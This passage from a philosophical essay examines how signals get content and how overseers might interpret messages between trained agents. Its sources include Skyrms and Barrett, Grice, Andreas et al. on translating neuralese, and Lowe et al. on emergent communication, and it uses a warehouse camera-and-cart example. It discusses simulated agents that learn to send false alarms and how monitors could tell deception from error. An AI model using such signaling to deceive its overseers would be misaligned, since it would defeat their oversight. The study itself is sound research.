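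Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, propose that a signal gets its content from the occasions on which sender and receiver have a common interest. They divide what the sender observes into a state and a context. In contexts where interests coincide, the interaction is an ordinary Lewis game, and its equilibrium gives the signal its content. The signal keeps that content in other contexts. For example, "wolf" would keep its meaning even if the boy who cried wolf used the word more often than everyone else put together, and a brand name can keep its meaning when sellers of fake handbags account for most of its uses.

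For the fireflies, the relevant context is an encounter between two members of *Photinus*. There the flash goes with a receptive female, so it means that the sender is a receptive *Photinus* female, and it is false when *Photuris* sends it. Functional content gives the same result. Skyrms and Barrett list four states: a *Photinus* female that is ready to mate, one that is not, a *Photuris* that is ready to eat, and one that is not. The vector of the flash is ⟨1, 0, 1, 0⟩ for senders, who benefit from both mating and eating, and ⟨1, 0, 0, 0⟩ for the male. Combining the two by taking the smaller entry for each state leaves only the receptive *Photinus*. Birch's rule also agrees if the nearest game with a separating equilibrium is the one without predators, which Skyrms and Barrett think is often the case but not guaranteed.

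The mating display is harder for this proposal to explain. Male and female disagree exactly when the male is of low quality, so the encounters with common interest include only high-quality males. This leaves a game with a single state, so a signal has no states to distinguish. Every behavior in these encounters comes from a high-quality male, so the display indicates quality no more than any other behavior does. Skyrms and Barrett accept that their conditions may not hold, in which case their account assigns no meaning.

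They also simulate how false signals could arise among agents that learn with urns and balls. First, a sender learns to signal whether there is a predator, and a receiver learns when to flee. The sender then gains a module that detects safe chances to deceive, when there is no predator and a fleeing receiver would leave food behind, as when capuchin monkeys give false alarms to steal bananas. The module can let the honest signal through or replace it with the alarm. If the receiver flees on one of these occasions, the sender's choices are reinforced with two balls. If the receiver stays, the receiver's own choice is reinforced with one.

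Safe chances to lie came up in a quarter of rounds. Skyrms and Barrett report that, after a million rounds of the second stage, lying on these occasions had a success rate of 0.896. The alarm usually kept its meaning because fleeing was still the right response often enough. When chances to lie were much more common, lying eventually destroyed the signal's meaning.

If the sender lies at every safe chance, there is a predator in two thirds of the rounds with an alarm. An overseer with a log of predators, signals and acts would see the same figures if the sender were honest but mistook half the harmless scenes for predators. To distinguish lying from error, the overseer also needs a record of when there was food to steal.

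### Where the repairs disagree

The accounts can diverge even when the agents' interests don't conflict. In the partial pooling example with three states, the sender uses signal 1 in states 1 and 2, and either signal 2 or signal 3 in state 3. Suppose it picks signal 2 only 1% of the time in state 3, and the receiver responds to signal 1 with act 1 in 99% of cases and act 2 in the rest. Skyrms and Barrett point out that the nearest separating equilibrium pairs each signal with the state of the same number. To reach it, both agents would only have to change what they do with the rarely used signal 2.

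On Birch's rule, signal 2 therefore means state 2. But the sender never uses it in state 2, and the receiver always responds to it with the act for state 3. Every use of the signal would be false, even though the agents have identical interests and coordinate perfectly whenever it occurs. The result is the same if the proportions are 51% and 49%. Birch allows for several measures of distance and says that content is indeterminate when they disagree, but the problem remains when they all select this equilibrium. Skyrms and Barrett use the nearest equilibrium only if it is close, and otherwise take the meaning from actual use. Signal 2 then means state 3, which is also its functional content.

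Skyrms and Barrett also say they agree with Shea and colleagues about signal 1, which they take to mean "state 1 or state 2". This is only sometimes correct. The baseline in this game is 1/3, the success rate of a receiver that always does the same act. If the receiver responds to signal 1 with act 1 99% of the time, it succeeds in state 2 only 1% of the time, far below the baseline. The functional content of signal 1 is then "state 1" alone. State 2 is part of the content only when the receiver chooses act 1 less than two thirds of the time.

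### The content of m2

The agents in the warehouse always have the same payoff, so Skyrms and Barrett's account applies to every round. The signal m2 means "spill or person". If glare occasionally makes the camera agent send m2 for a clear aisle, the protocol is still close to the equilibrium without glare, and those signals are false. We could not conclude that they are false from the probabilities.

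Functional content is more surprising. The baseline for both agents is 1.25, which they earn without signals if the cart stops every time. For m2 the calculation runs as follows:

| | Clear | Spill | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given m2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Payoff when the cart stops | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Payoff minus baseline | −1.25 | −0.25 | 2.75 |
| Weight | 0 | 0 | 1.375 |
| Functional content | 0 | 0 | 1 |

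So m2 means "person". It is false whenever the camera agent sends it for a spill, which is half the time. On the night shift, when spills are 25 times as common as people, the baseline rises to 2.88 because the cart would do best to go every time. Stopping still beats the baseline for a person but not for a spill, so m2 would still mean "person", though it would be false in 25 uses out of 26.

These false signals mislead no one. When there is a spill, the cart stops, which is the best thing it can do and what it would do if it could see the aisle.

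That alone does not refute the account. Someone who smells gas and shouts "fire" says something false even if everybody leaves the building as they should. A signal can also be false in most of its uses, as the snake call may be. But "fire" gets its meaning from elsewhere, and a false snake call sends monkeys up a tree for no benefit. Stopping for spills is useful, and it helps keep the cart's rule in place. Shea and colleagues' informal definition includes a state in the content if it helps to stabilise the agents' behaviour, so spills ought to be part of the content.

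The formula leaves spills out because it compares the payoff in a spill with an average over all states, and rounds with a spill have low payoffs whatever the cart does. Suppose the designers added a bonus of 1 point to every round with a spill, regardless of how the cart acted. Neither agent's choices could affect the bonus, so neither would have any reason to behave differently. But the payoff for stopping for a spill would now be 2, against a baseline of 1.5, and the functional content of m2 would become (0, 1/6, 5/6), or "spill or person". As a result, m2 would go from being false half the time to always being true, even though the agents used it in the same way.

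Shea and colleagues have a similar case with three equally likely states and two signals. The sender uses the first signal in states 1 and 2. The receiver's response earns 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, against a baseline of 4. Only the payoff in state 1 exceeds the baseline, so the signal means "state 1". The signal is therefore false in state 2, but they say that the mating display is the first of their cases in which a signal is sometimes false.

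They present the formula as provisional and acknowledge another problem with the baseline. In some games with costly signals, both agents do worse at a separating equilibrium than they would with no signals, so under the formula the signals have no functional content even though they match the states perfectly. One remedy they mention is to compare payoffs with nearby situations in which both agents do worse.

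The content of m2 depends on the comparison we choose. If we compare each round with what would have happened in the same state had the cart ignored signals, m2 has no content, because the cart would have stopped anyway and m2 gains nothing for either spills or people. If we instead compare it with what the cart would have done on m1, stopping rather than going gains 1 point for a spill and 12 for a person, so the vector is (0, 1/13, 12/13). This makes m2 mainly about people without making it false for spills. The designers' bonus doesn't affect this second comparison, which also gives "state 1 or state 2" for the signal with payoffs of 7 and 4. With more than two signals, though, someone would have to choose which other signal to compare with.

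The example is therefore evidence against the formula with its current baseline, but not against the idea behind it. An overseer who used the current formula would have to record a false report each time the camera agent correctly made the cart stop for a spill.

### What counts as deception

Skyrms defines deception without referring to false content. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises that of some other state, and it is deceptive if it does so systematically in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. So m2 always carries misinformation, since it raises the probability of a spill when there is a person and vice versa, but it is not deceptive, because it harms nobody.

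The central example is a game with three equally likely states. In each cell the sender's payoff comes first:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| State 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium, the sender uses signal 1 in states 1 and 2 and signal 2 in state 3. The receiver responds to signal 1 with act 3, the safe choice, and to signal 2 with act 2. If the receiver knew which of the first two states it was in, it could get a payoff of 10 instead of 8, but the sender's payoff would drop from 10 to 2. Skyrms calls signal 1 a half-truth and the sender a deceiver.

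Godfrey-Smith replies that the sender says less than it knows but does not deceive. Signal 1 means "state 1 or state 2", which is true. In deception, some uses of a signal maintain the habit of responding to it, while others would undermine that habit if they became more common. The firefly's flash has both kinds of use, but here the uses in states 1 and 2 maintain the habit equally. Shea and colleagues accordingly count a signal as deceptive only if it is false and induces the receiver to act in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver, so a low-quality male who displays and is refused has only attempted deception.

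This verdict also depends on the baseline. Act 3 earns the receiver 8, more than the 6.67 it would average without signals, so both states count towards the content of signal 1. If we instead compared signal 1 with signal 2, as seemed to work better in the warehouse, the receiver would lose 2 points in state 2 by doing act 3 rather than act 2. Signal 1 would then mean "state 1", and using it in state 2 would be deceptive. The comparison that corrects the content of m2 therefore also restores part of Skyrms's conclusion.

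Martínez objects to judging signals one at a time, because sender and receiver jointly build a code that has to serve both their interests. The equilibrium above is one reasonable compromise. At another equilibrium, the receiver always earns 10 and the sender earns 2 in states 1 and 2. There the receiver refuses ever to do act 3, so if the sender is manipulating the receiver at the first equilibrium, the receiver is manipulating the sender at this one. A code halfway between the two might seem the fairest, but it still contains signals that are deceptive by Skyrms's definition. The forum post *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* accepts much of this, but still distinguishes codes that reflect what a receiver needs to know for its decisions from codes that serve to control those decisions.

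Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, drop the requirement that the sender gain and the receiver lose. A white lie, for example, can benefit the hearer and disadvantage the teller. On their definition, something is deceptive if it has the function of causing misinformation (or of withholding information) and succeeds, where a thing's function is what explains why it exists. A monkey that gives an alarm call after mistaking a branch for a predator also causes misinformation, but the call is an error because alarm calls do not exist for that purpose. Artiga and Paternotte knew of no altruistic deception in nature, so they invented cases. Artiga, Birch and Martínez, in *The Meaning of Biological Signals*, describe a natural case that Birch has since suggested, in which adult pied babblers use a call that means "food" to lead young birds away from predators. Shea and colleagues could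 call this signal false, but it would not be deceptive by Shea and colleagues' definition.

The camera agent is not deceptive under any of these definitions when it sends m2 for a spill. The definitions differ on whether a sender that withholds what it knows is deceptive, so an overseer who wanted to detect deception in other agents would have to choose among them.

### Payoffs, history and the end of training

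An overseer could not work out functional content from a log of states, signals and acts, even if the log included the payoffs received. Under the good protocol, the cart never stops for a clear aisle and never goes when there is a spill or a person, so the log would contain only three of the game's six payoffs. The baseline depends on the other three, including the −8 for driving on when someone is in the way. The overseer would need the designers' payoff table, or would have to make the cart do the wrong thing and observe the payoff. Birch's rule also requires the payoffs, to find out what other equilibria the game has or nearly has. Skyrms and Barrett's rule requires knowing where the agents' interests coincide.

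The overseer must also know what keeps the protocol in place. Training qualifies as a selection process while it lasts, since Planer and Godfrey-Smith count any process that retains successful behaviour. But developers often stop training before they deploy agents, and after that, success and failure no longer change the networks' weights. If a signal has functional content only while selection maintains the protocol, m2 loses its content at the last update, even though the camera agent and the cart behave exactly as before.

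One way to avoid this is to define a signal's content by its history. The philosopher Ruth Millikan held that a signal's meaning depends on why it evolved. Artiga and Paternotte treat functions the same way, so a screwdriver is for driving screws even if nobody has ever used it. Godfrey-Smith prefers to look at why a signal stays in use. Skyrms and Barrett think this change is necessary because a signal's meaning can change, so the original reasons may fit an ancestor's signal better than the present one. Their argument is weaker for agents whose weights are fixed, because no later selection has given their signals a new function.

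Alternatively, the people who run the warehouse may do the selecting, by keeping the agents in service while the results are good and retraining or replacing them otherwise. The payoffs that matter would then be whatever those people care about, which may differ from the payoffs used in training. If they cared only about collisions with people, for example, spills might play no part in the explanation.

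As Skyrms and Barrett observe, the formula can be applied to agents that are not learning, or even to agents far from equilibrium. Selection is a separate requirement for calling the result content. Suppose the trained agents move to a warehouse where the aisle is clear three quarters of the time, has a spill the rest of the time, and never has a person in it. With the new frequencies, the baseline is 3 and stopping for a spill earns 1, so m2 has no functional content. If we keep the frequencies from training, m2 means "person" and is false every time it is sent. Skyrms and Barrett's method, applied to present use, gives "spill". If someone did walk into the aisle, the camera agent would send m2 and the cart would stop, as they learned to do in training, but an overseer would have no reason to expect this from the new warehouse's log.

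## Same belief or same action: two criteria of translation

Even if we knew exactly which states m2 is about, it could still be either a report about the aisle or an order to the cart. Lewis noticed this ambiguity in his own games and proposed resolving it by looking at which of the two agents has to deliberate.

### Signals that and signals to

Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, sets out Lewis's test for telling the two apart. If the sender can signal without deliberating but the receiver has to work out what to do, the signal is an indicative, a signal *that* something is so. If the sender works out what should be done and the receiver just does it, the signal is an imperative, a signal *to* do something. If both descriptions fit, the signal is neutral. A doctor who tells a patient which pills to take is using imperatives, because the patient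 usually couldn't work out the treatment from the diagnosis.

The distinction can change how an observer translates a code. California ground squirrels seem to have one alarm call for predators in the air and another for predators on the ground. But they sometimes give the aerial call when a ground predator is already close, and the ground call when a bird of prey is still far away. Huttegger suggests that the aerial call requires an immediate response, while the ground call leaves the receiver time to decide. An observer who translated the calls as names of predators would count these uses as mistakes.

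Huttegger thinks that simple signaling games have too little structure to support the distinction between indicatives and imperatives, so he adds deliberation to the game. Each agent chooses whether to deliberate as well as what to signal or do. In state 1 the pair earns 1 only if the sender deliberates, the receiver does not, and the receiver chooses act 1. In state 2 the pair earns 1 only if the receiver deliberates, the sender does not, and the receiver chooses act 2. When the agents coordinate perfectly, the signal for state 1 is an imperative and the signal for state 2 is an indicative.

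Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, reports Kevin Zollman's objection that both signals in this equilibrium identify the state and the act with certainty, whereas an indicative should identify only the state and an imperative only the act. Zollman's own game has one sender and two receivers who must do different acts. If the sender sends both receivers the same signal, it identifies the state, and the receivers respond to it with different acts. Zollman counts these signals as indicatives. If the sender sends them different signals, each signal always produces the same act but may occur in either state. Zollman counts these as imperatives.

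Lewis's test gives only a weak answer in the warehouse case. Huttegger counts any mechanism that processes inputs and leads to an output as deliberation, so both agents deliberate. The camera agent has the harder job, since it has to classify images while the cart only has to tell two signals apart, and this slightly favours translating the signal as "stop".

Zollman's criterion gives a clearer answer. It uses Skyrms's distinction between information about the state and information about the act. m2 carries perfect information about the act but not about the state, so it is an imperative. m1 identifies both, so it is neither an indicative nor an imperative. If the overseer's log has only two states, "clear" and "not clear", then m2 also identifies both and is no longer an imperative. The partition problem therefore affects a signal's mood as well as its content.

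Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues instead that simple signals describe and direct at the same time. A hen's food call has the function of bringing her chicks to eat, so it directs them to come. Coming is useful only if there is food, so the call also describes where food is. Millikan denies that such a call is a description and a command joined by "and". A creature that receives a pure description has to combine it with a goal before it can act, which requires some capacity for inference. The chicks act on the call without that step.

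This fits the cart well, because it has no goals to consult and nothing else to infer from. On Millikan's account, m2 would both describe a hazard and direct the cart to stop. However, Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the account applies too widely. In theories like Millikan's, something is a representation only if its receiver has the function of producing some effect in response to it. If that function is enough to make the representation a directive, then every representation is a directive, including those supposed to be purely descriptive.

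Chen distinguishes imperatives from indicatives in a game where the sender observes two features of the world and sends a two-part signal to a receiver that observes a third. At some equilibria, one part of the signal tracks the second feature and the other tracks the first, which determines whether the receiver also needs to consult the third before acting. Chen reads the part that tracks the first feature as a marker of mood. The signal is an imperative if the receiver can act on it alone, and an indicative if the receiver has to combine it with its own observation. In simulations with urn learning, about a third of the runs that reached an optimal equilibrium reached one with such a marker. Chen concedes that the marker could also be read as another indicative, about the first feature.

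By this standard, m2 is an imperative in the warehouse as it stands. If the cart could also take a detour, and did so on m2 whenever its load was urgent, it would have to combine m2 with information about its load. m2 would then be an indicative even though the camera agent had not changed, so an overseer can't tell a report from an order by studying the sender alone.

Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, prefers the criteria linguists use to classify clauses, and offers two models. One distinguishes assertions from directives by what they denote, and the other by their effect. A translator of agents' signals faces a similar choice when no available phrase preserves both what a signal indicates and what it brings about.

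### Translating neuralese

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) sets out this choice explicitly for neural agents. The agents exchange lists of 64 numbers, which the paper calls "neuralese". Nobody speaks both neuralese and English, and there are no texts in both to learn a dictionary from. But people can play the same games as the agents, so the paper pairs each neuralese signal with a phrase that human players use, by comparing how the two function in the game.

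Let s be what the sender observes, c what the receiver observes for itself, and a the receiver's act. A phrase m′ could be a translation of a signal m in either of two senses:

- Same belief: P(s | m, c) = P(s | m′, c)
- Same act: P(a | m, c) = P(a | m′, c)

Andreas and colleagues call the first criterion semantic and the second pragmatic. To show that they can conflict, they imagine three shapes and two languages. One language has a word for each shape, and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The receiver must pull one lever if the shape is large and another if it is small. The hexagon and the shape with few sides are large. The third shape has many sides and is small.

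Any translation of "hexagon" into the poorer language that guarantees the right act must mislead the receiver about the shape. "Many" is true of the hexagon, but it leaves an even chance that the shape is the small one, so the receiver can only guess which lever to pull. "Few" guarantees that the receiver pulls the right lever, but it makes the receiver certain of the wrong shape.

The reversed cart, which goes on m2 and stops on m1, shows the same conflict. By the criterion of belief, m2 still indicates a spill or a person. By the criterion of act, the best translation is "clear", because that would make a human driver go. Listing m2 as "clear" in a decoding table would dangerously mislead an overseer, who would think there was no spill or person when there was one.

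Andreas and colleagues choose the belief criterion. Preserving actions might be preferable if the only goal were for people and agents to work well together, but the researchers also want users to form true beliefs about how the system works.

"Belief" here does not mean a state of the receiving network. It is what an ideal observer would conclude from the signal by Bayes' rule, given the sender's rule and the frequencies of the states:

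β(m, c)(s) = P(m | s) · P(s, c) / Σ P(m | s′) · P(s′, c),

where the sum covers every state s′. When the receiver sees nothing but the signal, as in the warehouse, β is the list of probabilities after the signal that Shea and colleagues use for informational content. The cart need not have any beliefs for m2 to have a translation.

The translation score measures how far apart the two beliefs are, averaged over the situations in which both the signal and the phrase are likely to be used:

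q(m, m′) = E[ KL( β(m, c) ‖ β(m′, c) ) | m, m′ ].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a score of 0 means the beliefs always agree. The best translation of m is the phrase with the lowest score. Since real games have too many states to sum over, Andreas and colleagues estimate the score from random samples. They compute the agents' probabilities from a model of the trained network and the human probabilities from a second model fitted to transcripts of people playing.

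A more conventional translator would choose the phrase that people use most often in the situations where the agent sends m. If warehouse staff mostly said "okay" whatever they saw, it would translate m2 as "okay". Belief matching avoids this, because "okay" would leave the probabilities of the states unchanged. It can also select a rare phrase that fits better. For example, some drivers might report their absolute position and others their position relative to something else. If only one group's phrases produce exactly the same beliefs as the agents' signals, the method will select that group's phrases, however few people use them. The proof of this assumes that the groups share no phrases.

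### The bound on lost reward

The score ignores acts, but Andreas and colleagues prove that a low score limits how much a translation can worsen decisions in a simple game with one signal, one act and payoffs between 0 and 1. They assume that receivers are rational and choose the act with the highest expected payoff given their belief. If every translation has a score of at most D, measured with natural logarithms, a receiver who relies on the translations loses on average at most √(2D) compared with one who knows the sender's language.

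The proof compares the belief p that the original signal would produce with the belief p′ that the translation produces. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that p and p′ assign to the same event.

1. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that KL is at least 2δ². So δ is at most √(D/2), and another standard result, Jensen's inequality, extends this to the average over situations.
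2. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, replacing p with p′ changes the expected payoff of any given act by at most δ.
3. Let a be the best act given p and a′ the best act given p′. Under p′, a is worth at least its value under p minus δ, and a′ is worth at least as much as a.
4. Returning from p′ to p can reduce the value of a′ by at most another δ. The total loss is therefore at most 2δ, which is at most 2√(D/2) = √(2D).

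This bound is informative only if D is below 0.5, because no one can lose more than 1 in such a game. To keep the guaranteed maximum loss to a tenth of the payoff range, D can be no more than about 0.005, which is roughly the divergence between a belief of 50:50 and one of 55:45. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives a divergence of 0.69 and a bound of 1.18, while the actual loss when the target is a hexagon is 0.5.

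If the translation rules out a state that the original signal leaves open, the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. This can easily happen. Suppose warehouse staff doing the camera agent's job used only the phrases "clear", "spill" and "person", and never made a mistake. None of these phrases leaves open both of the states that m2 leaves open, so none has a finite score as a translation of m2. Yet a human driver who heard either "spill" or "person" would stop and lose nothing.

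If the staff confused spills with people 5% of the time, the scores would be finite, but "spill" and "person" would tie at 1.20 bits. On the night shift, when spills are 25 times as common as people, "spill" would have the lower score, 0.11 bits against 0.60. The overseer's dictionary would then translate m2 as "spill", and the overseer would probably not think of a person, even though people are the main reason to have the cart stop. Matching actions would not separate the two phrases, because a driver stops on both.

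The bound also covers only rational receivers, so it doesn't apply to the reversed cart.

### Colours, birds and cars

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In two, both players saw a pair of colours or bird photographs, and the sender had to indicate which was the target. The human phrases came from existing collections of colour names and bird descriptions. In the third, each player had to drive a car across a small map without seeing the other player's car or colliding with it. For this task, the researchers recorded nearly 400 games between pairs of online workers, with more than 2,000 messages, and set aside 100 games for testing.

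To test belief, they gave a listener a translated signal and two possible states, and asked which state the sender had been in. Random guessing would be right half the time. They compared their method with random translation and with "direct" translation, which picks the phrase that most often co-occurs with the signal.

Belief matching did best in both the colour and bird tasks, whether the agent was the sender or the receiver. The human listener did slightly better with translated neuralese colour names than with human ones, which suggests that the agents found a better way to distinguish colours than the people in the data.

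The driving game was much harder. These are the shares of correct guesses:

| Translation | Agent's signal, human listener | Human's phrase, agent listener |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Direct | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Belief matching | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Without translation, agents guessed correctly from other agents' signals 85% of the time, and the human listener guessed correctly from human phrases 77% of the time. An overseer using the belief-matching dictionary would be right about the sender's situation 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so belief matching recovered only a modest part of what the signals conveyed.

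The "human listener" was a statistical model rather than a person. It scored how well the words of a phrase fitted a state, and it agreed with real people on 83% of colour judgments and 77% of those about birds and driving. With only two options, each disagreement turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. If the model also disagreed with people on 23% of translated signals, real people could have scored anywhere from 34% to 80%. These extremes are unlikely, but the uncertainty is large compared with a 7-point lead over chance.

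To test behaviour as well, the researchers replayed a person's recorded moves and messages, translated the messages for an agent, and let the agent drive the other car. Pairs completed the task 67% of the time with either belief matching or direct translation and 64% with random translation, compared with 71% for two agents with a shared language. The average reward varied more, from 1.35 with random translation to 1.54 with belief matching, and two agents with a shared language earned 1.93. Because most pairs finished even with random translation, completing the task is poor evidence that anyone understood the signals. And since the recorded person did not respond to the agent's messages, the test could not show whether people would drive better with translations of neuralese.

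### Signaling without listening

A dictionary built from the sender's rule can also assign meanings to signals that have no effect. In the bad equilibrium in the warehouse, belief matching would translate m2 as "spill" with a perfect score of 0, even though the cart stops whichever signal it receives.

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found that trained networks can end up in a similar condition. They distinguish positive signaling, where an agent's signals depend statistically on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where some signal makes another agent act differently than an empty signal would. In simple games where both agents could signal and act, agents learned positive signaling without positive listening. Their signals predicted their own next act but had no influence on their partner. Agents seem to have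 no reason to send informative signals that no one uses, and Lowe and colleagues explain these signals as a by-product of the task and of how the networks were built.

They also found that most measures then in use detected only signaling. Researchers listed the signals an agent sent in each situation, or computed the mutual information between its signals and its own later acts. Some measured how predictable the signals were, but this tests neither property, because an agent that always sends the same signal is perfectly predictable.

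Correlating signals with the *receiver's* acts is better but can still fail. In one example, the payoffs change at random every round, and the first agent always truthfully announces what it will do. The second agent uses the announcement to choose its best response, but because that also depends on the payoffs, it plays act 1 and act 2 equally often after either announcement. The overall correlation is therefore zero, even though the second agent listens every time. Signals and acts can also correlate when the receiver ignores the signals. If the cart had its own view of the aisle and ignored the camera agent, it would still stop whenever m2 came up, and the log would show a perfect correlation.

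Lowe and colleagues therefore propose measuring the causal influence of communication by intervening on the signal. They keep the receiver's situation fixed, substitute each possible signal in turn and record how the probabilities of the receiver's acts change. In the warehouse, an overseer could do this, preferably in a simulator, by sending the cart m1 when the camera agent had sent m2. A cart that relied on the signal would go, while a cart with its own view would still stop.

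Their formula weights each signal by how likely the sender is to send it in that situation. This works for agents that choose signals with some randomness, as theirs did. But the camera agent always sends the same signal in a given state, so the other signal would have a weight of zero. The measured influence would then be 0 bits, even though the cart relies completely on the signals. If m1 and m2 had equal weights, the measured influence would be 1 bit.

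Another group, working at the same time, used causal influence to train agents as well as to measure them. Lowe and colleagues report that rewarding agents for influencing others improved their performance in several settings. But influence can also be harmful. With equal weights, the reversed cart also scores 1 bit.

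## Speaker meaning and the agents' intentions

A police officer can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving at the driver. A measure of causal influence would score the two alike, because the car stops either way, but only the officer who waves means something by it. The philosopher Paul Grice used these cases in *Meaning* (1957) to support the view that meaning comes from the intentions of whoever produces a signal. If that is right, the overseer has to ask whether the camera agent intended anything by sending m2 and, if so, what.

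### Natural and non-natural meaning

Grice starts from two uses of the word "mean". Spots can mean that a patient has measles, and three rings on the bell of a bus can mean that the bus is full. He calls the meaning of the spots natural and that of the rings non-natural, and gives five tests for telling them apart:

| Test | Spots and measles | Rings and the full bus |
|---|---|---|
| Can we add "but it isn't so"? | No | Yes, the conductor may be mistaken |
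| Can we speak of "what is meant by" it? | No | Yes |
| Does it follow that somebody meant, or should have meant, something by it? | No | Yes, the conductor |
| Can a phrase in quotation marks follow "mean"? | No | Yes |
| Can we rephrase it as "The fact that … means that …"? | Yes | No |

The results for m2 are mixed. An overseer can say "m2 means there is a spill or a person, but this time it was only glare", which natural meaning does not allow. A decoding table also pairs m2 with a phrase in quotation marks, as we can do for the bell but not for the spots. On the other hand, the overseer can just as well report what they learn from the log by saying "The fact that the camera agent sent m2 means that there is a spill or a person", and it is doubtful that anybody meant anything by m2.

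Grice rejects a causal theory of meaning that would suit trained agents well. Charles Stevenson had proposed, roughly, that a sign has meaning if some attitude tends to cause speakers to produce the sign, and the sign tends to cause that attitude in hearers, as a result of conditioning during the sign's use in communication. Grice replies that people tend to put on a tail coat when they are going to a dance, and onlookers have learned to infer this, but putting on a tail coat doesn't mean that one is going to a dance. Stevenson could exclude this case by insisting that the conditioning occur during "use in communication", but then the theory would assume what it was supposed to explain.

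Signaling games offer a way around the circularity Grice objects to, because we can describe how the two agents' rules shape each other without mentioning meaning. The camera agent learned to send m2 only because of how the cart responds, whereas people would wear tail coats to dances even if no onlooker drew a conclusion from it. This does not answer Grice's other objection, that a causal theory covers only what a sign means in general, while a speaker may mean something else by it on a particular occasion. He suspects that what people mean on particular occasions is the more basic notion.

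### The three intentions

Grice builds up his analysis by trying simpler ones first. Suppose someone leaves another man's handkerchief near a murder scene so that a detective will suspect its owner. The person intends the detective to form a belief, but the handkerchief doesn't mean that its owner is the murderer. The plan depends on the detective not noticing this intention. Grice therefore adds that the speaker must also intend the audience to recognise the speaker's intention.

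This is still too weak. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a platter. He intends her to believe that John is dead, and no doubt intends her to recognize that intention. Similarly, a child who feels faint may let its mother see how pale it is. Herod and the child openly let someone know something without telling them. Salome can see that John is dead whether or not she recognizes Herod's intentions.

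Grice compares showing a man a photograph of his wife being too familiar with someone and showing him a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would arouse his suspicion even if he came across it by accident. The drawing would do so only if he thought the person who drew it wanted to inform him and was not just doodling. Grice concludes that the drawing, unlike the photograph, has non-natural meaning.

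A speaker who means something by a signal therefore has three intentions:

1. The audience should respond in a certain way, for example by believing something.
2. The audience should recognise that the speaker intends this response.
3. This recognition should be part of the audience's reason for the response.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) illustrates the intentions behind speaker meaning with a driver who flashes her headlights at an oncoming car at night. The other driver wonders why, realises that she wants him to think his lights are off, and concludes that they must be. The flash is evidence about his lights only once he sees what she is trying to do.

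A deliberate frown seems to pose a problem for Grice because it shows displeasure as well as a spontaneous one does. He answers that it does so only if the onlooker takes it as meant to show displeasure. An onlooker who knew the frown was deliberate but saw no such purpose in it would have little reason to think the person was displeased.

The analysis also covers attempts to get people to act. Someone who throws a banknote out of the window to make a greedy visitor leave doesn't mean anything by it, because the visitor would chase the money whether or not he recognised the intention, but someone who points at the door does mean something. The response must also be something the audience can control. Grice imagines a person who blushes whenever he recognises a special grunt and the grunter's wish to make him blush. The grunt wouldn't mean anything, because recognising the wish causes the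 blush without being a reason for it.

Only the immediate effect that a speaker intends counts towards meaning. If a speaker gives someone information to get him to do something, the intended action is not part of what the speaker meant. This would settle whether m2 is a report or an order, provided the camera agent had intentions of the right kind. If the agent wanted the cart to believe there was a hazard and expected it to stop as a result, m2 would mean "spill or person". If the agent wanted the cart to stop because it had been told to, m2 would mean "stop", although the log would be the same.

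### Hidden intentions and missing conventions

P. F. Strawson described a case that meets all three conditions but isn't communication. A man plants evidence for a claim, knowing that a second man is watching him. The watcher doesn't know he has been noticed. He can see that the evidence is staged, but he trusts the first man not to want him to believe anything false, so he accepts the claim because he recognises the intention behind the staging. The first man planned all of this, yet he hasn't told the watcher anything, because the watcher doesn't know he was meant to see through the staging. The handout *Grice on Meaning* gives Strawson's remedy, which is to add a fourth intention, that the audience should recognise the second one.

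Stephen Schiffer argued that adding clauses to a definition of speaker meaning will never be enough. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from him, Alice wants Bob to leave the room and sings "Moon Over Miami" in a raucous voice. She intends him to realise that she wants him gone, and to leave partly for that reason, but she also wants him to think that she is relying on the noise alone to make him leave. We could add a clause requiring her to be open about this too. But in a second version of the example, Alice is open about it and hides an intention one level higher, and Schiffer held that such examples could be continued indefinitely.

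Schiffer therefore required common knowledge between speaker and audience that the speaker has the relevant intentions. Critics object that this would require people to know infinitely many things, which nobody can do. But according to the encyclopedia, people need only be able to work out as many levels of this knowledge as a situation calls for, which in practice is few. Grice did not accept Schiffer's requirement.

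John Searle objects that, without a convention, the right intentions may not be enough for a speaker to mean something by an utterance. In his example, Italian troops capture an American soldier in the Second World War. The soldier wants them to think that he is a German officer, but the only German he knows is a line of poetry, "Kennst du das Land, wo die Zitronen blühen?" (Do you know the land where the lemon trees bloom?). He recites it, hoping they will take him to be telling them that he is German. Searle denies that the soldier means "I am a German officer" by those words, because that isn't what the words mean. Grice replies that the example, if described carefully enough, is not a counterexample.

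The camera agent's signal has a settled use, while the soldier's words have none that fits his purpose. But unlike the soldier, the agent may not intend anything by its signal.

### From convention to speaker meaning

Lewis argued in *Convention* that people who follow a signaling convention also mean something in Grice's sense. We can see why by applying Lewis's definition of convention to the sexton, who sees the British coming by sea and hangs two lanterns.

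The sexton wants Revere to prepare for an attack by sea and expects him to do so on seeing two lanterns. He hangs them for that reason, so he intends the response. Both men know the code, and each knows that the other knows it and wants it to work. Revere can therefore work out why the sexton hung two lanterns, and the sexton can expect him to. Two lanterns in a belfry are evidence about the British only if someone has hung them according to the code. Revere has a reason to prepare for an attack by sea because he understands what the sexton is doing, and the sexton is relying on that understanding.

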